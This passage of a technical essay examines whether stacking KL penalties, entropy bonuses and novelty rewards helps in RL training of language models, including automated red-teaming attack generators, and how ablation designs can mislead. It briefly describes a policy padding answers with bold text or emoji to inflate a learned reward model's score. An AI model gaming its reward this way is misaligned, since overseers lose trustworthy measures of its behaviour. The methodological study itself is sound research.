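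Müller and Cayci's results weaken another common claim, that entropy regularization makes optimization converge faster. They study natural policy gradient, an algorithm that accounts for how much each update changes the policy's probabilities. With exact gradients and an entropy or KL term of weight τ, the policy's distance from the regularized optimum falls like $e^{-\tau\eta k}$ after k updates with step size η. But they show that the error also falls exponentially without a regularizer, like $e^{-\Delta\eta k}$, where Δ reflects how much worse the next-best actions are.

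The regularized method has a second source of error, since its target differs from the unregularized optimum by about $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. A small τ makes the target accurate but progress slow. The best compromise leaves an error of about

$$e^{-\sqrt{\Delta\eta k}}.$$

If Δηk is 100, the regularized method's error is around $e^{-10}$ and the unregularized method's is around $e^{-100}$, ignoring less important factors. However, exact gradients make the unregularized method look better than it would with sampling, because it can't lose a good answer by failing to sample it.

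Experiments on language models show that regularizers can help during training. Dai and colleagues got their best results from a surprise bonus that had dropped to zero by the end of training, and Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty prevented instabilities when samples came from an old policy. It is still conjecture that a KL penalty and an entropy bonus help in different ways. Researchers could test this by comparing the two terms together against a single KL penalty with the same total weight and the flattened reference. Both setups would have the same best policy, so any lasting difference in the learning curves would have to come from how the terms act during training. If the curves coincided across repeated runs, that would be strong evidence against the argument for this pair.

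### Blocking each other's exploits

The third argument is that the terms fail in different ways. No regularizer measures exactly the variety that people want, so a policy can score well on any one of them with worthless output. If an output that exploits one term loses more under another than it gains, the combination is harder to exploit than each term alone.

The obvious failure in red teaming is to repeat one successful attack. The table compares four other behaviors with this one, and "better" means that the behavior improves the term's contribution to the objective. The novelty rewards compare an output's words or meaning with a memory of past outputs, and the reward for meaning uses the closest match in that memory.

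| Behavior | KL penalty | Entropy bonus | Novelty of words | Novelty of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nonsense | Worse | Better | Better | Usually better |
| Endless rewordings of one attack | Better | Better | Better | Little change |
| The same hundred attacks in every batch | Better | Better | Little change | Little change |
| One attack at a time, on changing topics | Little change | Little change | Better | Better |

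The KL penalty and the entropy bonus differ only in how they treat nonsense, which the KL penalty discourages and the entropy bonus does not. That is a good reason to add a KL penalty to an entropy bonus, but not the reverse, unless the reference policy is itself narrow. In that case, the penalty keeps the fine-tuned policy narrow, and an entropy bonus counteracts this. The case for novelty rewards is stronger because they discourage a policy from producing the same hundred attacks indefinitely, which neither of the other terms does.

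The argument relies on the terms having different weaknesses, but the table shows that three of the four also share one, which is that they reward endless rewording. Adding more such terms strengthens the incentive to reword, and only a good measure of meaning counteracts it. In a similar result from Bullwinkel and colleagues, an entropy bonus increased both measured kinds of diversity, but most of the added variety was superficial.

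Whether the KL penalty blocks nonsense also depends on the weights. To cancel a novelty gain of 1 for nonsense that is $e^{200}$ times less likely than an ordinary prompt, β must be at least 0.005, five times the value Hong and colleagues used. But a stronger penalty also lowers the reward for good outputs that are unusual. At β = 0.005, a sensible attack that is $e^{50}$ times less likely than an ordinary prompt loses 0.25.

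The same logic applies to reward exploits. Zhao, Ye and colleagues mention that a policy may fill its answers with bold text or emoji to get a higher score from a learned reward model. A KL penalty discourages this if the reference model rarely writes that way, but an entropy bonus doesn't, since there are many ways to place emoji in an answer.

There is some direct evidence that safeguards with different weaknesses work better together. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, PPO stopped over-optimizing only with both an ensemble and a small KL penalty. MoDA's accuracy collapsed when its training rewarded only diversity. But in Zheng and colleagues' red-teaming runs with LoRA, removing the KL penalty made little difference while a gibberish penalty and an entropy bonus remained. So a term can be a valuable safeguard even if another term could replace it.

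The idea that blocked exploits explain the gains in the red-teaming ablations is still a conjecture, because those experiments mostly reported overall scores. Researchers could test it by removing each term in turn and having people sort the outputs into nonsense, rewordings, repeated ideas and new ideas. If the conjecture is right, removing the KL penalty should mainly increase nonsense, and removing a novelty reward based on meaning should mainly increase repeated ideas. If every removal increased the same failure, or if scores fell without any increase in these failures, the gains would need another explanation.

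### Different stages of training

The last argument is that each term helps at a different stage of training. Early in training, successes are rare and an entropy bonus keeps the policy trying different things. Once the policy has found successes it can repeat, a novelty reward encourages it to look for others. Late in training, when the policy has moved far from the reference, a KL penalty limits further drift.

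We can use a two-answer example to test whether terms with constant weights behave this way. The reference model recommends a book 80% of the time and a scarf 20%, and both answers earn equal rewards. The novelty reward subtracts ν times the share of remembered answers that match the new one. The table shows how much more each term gives a scarf than a book as the policy narrows. We assume the memory is 90% books in the middle stage and 98% in the late stage.

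| Stage | Probability of a book | KL penalty | Entropy bonus | Novelty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 0 | 1.39α | 0 |
| Middle | 95% | 1.56β | 2.94α | 0.80ν |
| Late | 99.9% | 5.52β | 6.91α | 0.96ν |

The argument is right about the start of training. Only the entropy bonus has any effect then, because the policy still equals the KL penalty's reference and the novelty reward's memory is empty. But the bonus's effect grows as the policy narrows, and if α and β are equal, it exceeds the KL penalty's effect by 1.39 at every stage. A bonus with a constant coefficient therefore keeps affecting the policy after the start.

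The assumption about timing is therefore the argument's weak point. If entropy is useful only early in training, a developer should remove the bonus later. Experiments with schedules mostly support this. Dai and colleagues' surprise bonus helped only when its weight fell during training, and Xu and colleagues' constant entropy bonus caused problems only late in training. Raising entropy first and lowering it later worked best for Chen and colleagues' math model, but not for their general-purpose one.

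These results support changing a weight over time, which doesn't require several terms. In the gridworld of Neu and colleagues, methods with a single entropy term whose weight declined during training generally did slightly better than those that penalized divergence from the previous policy. Stopping earlier may also be a simpler substitute for a KL penalty late in training, since Gao and colleagues found that it had much the same effect on the gold score as a larger β.

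The effect of a novelty reward depends more naturally on the stage of training, because the reward relies on a memory that fills as training proceeds. A count-based bonus, for example, shrinks automatically as an answer becomes familiar. An entropy bonus could plausibly help early in training and a novelty reward later, but none of the red-teaming ablations compared the same term in different periods.

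In a simple test, researchers could divide training into thirds and switch off one term in one third at a time, keeping everything else the same. If the argument is right, removing the entropy bonus would do most harm in the first third, and removing the KL penalty would do most harm in the last. If the timing made no difference, or if one term with a well-chosen schedule worked as well as all the terms together, covering different stages of training would not require several terms.

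## What an ablation can and cannot show about redundancy

Suppose a developer adds the same KL penalty to an objective twice, each with a weight of 0.05, and the model does best at a total weight of 0.10. Removing either copy halves the total weight, so the model gets worse. A researcher who ran the usual ablation would conclude that both copies contribute, although they are identical.

In an invented example, a model scores 0.55 with no penalty, 0.70 with a penalty weight of 0.05 and 0.75 with a weight of 0.10. If the training objective contains two copies of the penalty, each weighted 0.05, removing one lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.70, but doubling the weight of the other restores it. So if adding a term raises the score while the other weights stay fixed, that doesn't show that the term does something distinct, because the other terms may have been too weak without it.

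The opposite mistake is also possible. If each copy had a weight of 0.10, the total would be too high, and removing either one would improve the score. A researcher might then remove both and end up with no penalty.

Regularizers used in practice are rarely identical, but a KL penalty and an entropy bonus both include the policy's entropy. Hong and colleagues gave the entropy bonus ten times the KL penalty's weight, so removing the bonus cuts the total weight on entropy to one eleventh. Any change in the results could come from that reduction, whether or not a separate entropy bonus offers anything that a stronger KL penalty lacks.

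### Ablation designs and interactions

Researchers can add single terms to a baseline (add-one), remove single terms from the full system (leave-one-out), or test every combination of terms (a factorial design). With two terms, a factorial design requires four versions of the system. The numbers in the invented example below are diversity scores.

| | No novelty reward | Novelty reward |
|---|---|---|
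| No entropy bonus | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.26 | 0.42 |

In an add-one ablation, the entropy bonus is worth 0.06 and the novelty reward 0.20. In a leave-one-out ablation, they are worth 0.02 and 0.16. Each term helps in both designs, but the entropy bonus loses two thirds of its value once the novelty reward is there. The interaction measures this overlap:

$$0.42-0.26-0.40+0.20=-0.04.$$

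The interaction is the combined gain, 0.22, minus the sum of the separate gains, 0.26, which gives −0.04. A value of zero would mean the gains add up exactly. The negative value means the terms are partly redundant on this measure at these weights. If researchers add the terms one at a time, as many papers do, the first one gets credit for the shared 0.04.

The two simpler designs can give very different results. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) tested components of a training recipe for mathematical reasoning on a model with 8 billion parameters. The components weren't regularizers of the kind discussed here, but the problem is the same. Adding a fix for numerical precision in the model's last layer to an early version of the recipe raised the estimated ceiling on its pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Removing the fix from the finished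 recipe made little difference. The paper explains that the fix mainly helps losses like GRPO's, and the finished recipe used a different loss.

A factorial design would reveal such a pattern, but the interaction it measures still depends on the weights. With the scores above, the duplicated KL penalty has an interaction of 0.75 − 0.70 − 0.70 + 0.55 = −0.10, which correctly suggests redundancy. If one copy of the penalty, at a weight of 0.05, were too weak to prevent collapse and the model scored only 0.57, the interaction would be +0.16, and two identical terms would appear to reinforce each other.

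A negative interaction can mislead too, because many scores have a maximum. If two terms each raise a success rate from 60% to 90%, using both can't raise it to 120%, however different the terms are.

Comparing only the full system with the bare baseline is even less informative. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measured how many successful groups of answers small models needed in order to learn. Models trained with both a KL penalty and GRPO's division by the standard deviation needed about as many groups as models trained with neither. That comparison alone can't show whether the two changes did nothing or had opposite effects that canceled.

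The number of training runs in a factorial design grows quickly with the number of terms. Hong's method has four added terms, counting the KL penalty and both novelty rewards, so switching each on or off gives 16 versions. Testing three weights for each gives 81.

### What a fair comparison requires

As the duplicated penalty suggests, the most important safeguard is to retune the remaining weights after removing a term. This avoids crediting the removed term with an effect that a larger weight on another term would also produce. When the removed term is an entropy bonus, retuning means trying larger KL weights, including the sum of the original KL and entropy weights.

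A fair comparison gives both versions the same amount of tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the tuning budget can change which algorithm ranks higher. It also found that the settings that matter most differ between algorithms and tasks, so retuning only the learning rate may miss a more important setting.

Tuning a system more tends to raise its best score even if the extra trials find no better settings. Suppose all settings are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 5 runs will be about 2.3 points above the mean and the best of 20 about 3.7, so a full system with 20 trials would beat a reduced one with 5 by about 1.4 points through luck alone. Rerunning the winning settings with new seeds and using only the new scores removes this bias.

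The range of regularizer weights also matters. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a sweep can miss the best performance, and that every setting needs enough runs to estimate its average performance. If the score is still rising at the largest weight tried, the range was too narrow to test the reduced system fairly.

When quality and diversity trade off, as they did when Zhao and colleagues lowered the attack weight in Hong's method, researchers can compare whole frontiers, because retuning for a single score isn't enough. For each system, they vary the weights, plot quality against diversity, and keep the points where no other point is better on one measure without being worse on the other. If the system without the term reaches a quality of 0.80 and a diversity of 0.45, a full system at 0.75 and 0.45 has gained nothing from the term, even if it is more diverse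 than the system in the original ablation. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* makes a similar comparison for reward and KL divergence, testing its method against PPO over a range of penalty weights.

A term can also preserve diversity just by slowing training down. After 500 updates, two policies may have moved very different distances from the reference, and the slower one will often be more varied. Comparing them at the same KL divergence from the reference controls for this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares PPO and GRPO by the reward they gain at each KL divergence, up to about 9 nats in one setting. Some runs leveled off before reaching that distance, so a matched comparison only works over the range that both methods cover. Matching by KL divergence is also a poor test of novelty rewards, which are meant to move the policy toward outputs the reference rarely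 produces. Matching compute makes more sense for those rewards, and it also counts the compute used to search a memory of past outputs.

Even with equal compute, the answer can depend on when training stops. Khatri and colleagues fit the pass rate R after an amount of compute C with the curve

$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They found that methods which look better with little compute can end up worse with more. In their leave-one-out runs, most versions had similar ceilings but different efficiencies. Replacing the recipe's loss with the one from DAPO, for example, left the ceiling about the same but lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77. By the ceiling, the better loss was redundant. By the speed of training, it was not.

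Researchers should also measure diversity with a metric that no term in the comparison rewards. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks with good scores on standard diversity metrics often relied on a small set of tactics, so having people read some of the outputs also helps.

### How many runs are enough

Changing only the random seed changes the result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually report. The project's earlier comparisons of recipes had ignored this variation. Small test sets add more noise. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it was expanded from 36 samples to 500.

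*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives a rule of thumb for the number of seeds:

$$n\approx\frac{8}{(\Delta/s)^2},$$

where Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of that difference from seed to seed. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ at the usual 5% significance level.

Overlap is hard to measure because detecting it can take many seeds. Suppose the invented diversity scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, independently for each version. By the rule, detecting the entropy bonus's gain of 0.06 over the baseline takes about 4 seeds per version, while detecting its gain of 0.02 on top of the novelty reward takes about 36. Detecting the interaction of −0.04 takes about 18, because its estimate combines the noise of four versions. With the three seeds that many papers use, researchers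 could easily find that the bonus helps on its own and learn almost nothing about whether it still helps in the full system.

Finding no significant difference isn't evidence of redundancy, since a noisy experiment will often miss a real difference. The guide recommends choosing a margin in advance, such as 0.02, and claiming equivalence only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within it. If removing a term changes diversity by −0.01, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.03, the term might be redundant or might add as much as 0.05 to diversity, more than twice the margin. An interval from −0.015 to +0.005 would support calling the term redundant for practical purposes on that task.

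### What happened when researchers varied the other settings

The largest study of this kind, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), found that most of the benefit disappeared. The researchers trained more than 250,000 agents to control five simulated robots. They warn that changing one choice while keeping related ones fixed "may be misleading", so they drew related settings at random, trained three agents per combination, and compared the 95th percentile of the scores for each option. That is roughly the best score a developer could expect after trying 20 random combinations of the other settings.

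The regularizers that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested included an entropy bonus, a KL term with a fixed normal distribution as its reference, and a KL term that compared the policy with the one that had gathered the data, much like a step penalty. On four of the five robots, none helped significantly. They suggest that PPO's limit on each update made the KL terms redundant, and that careful initialization gave enough exploration without an entropy bonus.

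On the fifth robot, HalfCheetah, all the constraint regularizers helped, especially the one on entropy. But the gain hardly depended on where the researchers set the constraint. They infer that the gain came from the strong penalty at the start of training, before the algorithm adjusted the penalty's weight. A developer might get the same benefit from a temporary penalty.

These results are good evidence that an ordinary ablation can overstate what a regularizer adds to PPO. They are weaker evidence about language models, where the reference is a pretrained model rather than a normal distribution. The study measured only reward, so a regularizer that made the robots' movements more varied without improving them would have counted as useless.

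*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz et al., 2024) came close to a full factorial design. The experiments used simulated robots and an algorithm with a critic, a network that estimates future reward and tends to overestimate it. They covered three regularizers for the critic's estimates, three general ones for neural networks, and three that help a network keep learning. Choosing one or none from each group gave 64 versions of the algorithm, which were tested on 14 tasks with 10 seeds each.

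The critic regularizers usually became unnecessary, and often harmful, once the agent had a regularizer from another group. Layer normalization, a general technique that rescales the signals inside a network, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. So two terms can be redundant even when their formulas and stated purposes have little in common. Other combinations remained beneficial. For example, layer normalization with periodic network resets did exceptionally well on one set of tasks when the agent made many updates per step.

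No single ranking held everywhere, though. Layer normalization did very poorly on a second benchmark, and one critic regularizer remained useful on the first. The 64 versions also differ only in which methods they include, so a weaker setting of the critic regularizers might have done less harm.

Some of the language model experiments pass part of this test. Hong and colleagues' full method, Ouyang and colleagues' pretraining gradients and the reward model ensembles all still helped when researchers varied the KL weight. However, Hong and colleagues didn't retune anything after removing the entropy bonus alone. In all three cases, the added terms use information that neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus provides: past outputs, pretraining text or extra reward models.

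### Does stacking make the weights easier to choose?

Redundant terms may still be useful because developers can't retune every weight for every new model and dataset. A combination that works over a wide range of weights may be worth having even if one perfectly tuned term could perform as well. Khatri and colleagues make this argument for their own recipe. The precision fix barely mattered for their 8-billion-parameter model, but it helped when they trained a much larger one. They also kept their preferred loss partly because it was less sensitive to its clipping threshold than DAPO's loss was.

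*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) offers a way to test such claims. It defines an algorithm's sensitivity as its average score when researchers tune it separately for each task, minus its average score with the best single setting for all tasks.

Suppose a KL penalty alone scores 0.80 on each of two tasks when its weight is tuned separately for each, but averages 0.65 with the best shared weight. Its sensitivity is the difference, 0.15. Suppose also that adding an entropy bonus leaves the separately tuned scores at 0.80 but raises the shared-weight average to 0.75, which reduces the sensitivity to 0.05. An ablation that retunes the weights for each task would find no benefit from the bonus, but a developer who could tune only once would gain 0.10.

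Their own results give reason not to assume that this happens. They tested variants of PPO that normalize its inputs or learning signals. Some of these were supposed to make tuning easier, for example by letting a single entropy weight suit more tasks. In more than 4 million runs, the variants that improved tuned performance also increased sensitivity. The others had a negligible effect on performance and changed sensitivity only slightly.

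The evidence on entropy bonuses is also discouraging. *Magistral* reports that the same bonus weight let entropy fall on mathematics data and made it rise excessively on a mixture of mathematics and code. Raising the upper clipping threshold worked better on both. In *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (2024), which trains simulated robots, combining an entropy bonus with a KL penalty led to instability, and the two weights were hard to tune together. Hong's method worked across a wide range of entropy weights, but its default settings failed against models that were harder to attack.

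A flat response to one weight is weak evidence of robustness, as the duplicated penalty shows. Suppose any total weight from 0.05 to 0.15 works well. A developer using a single penalty has to choose a weight within that range, but if one copy is fixed at 0.05, the other can have any weight from 0 to 0.10. Varying only the second weight would make the method look very easy to tune, but only because the first copy was already well tuned. To find out whether stacking regularizers makes tuning easier, researchers would have to vary all the weights together and test the same settings on new tasks.
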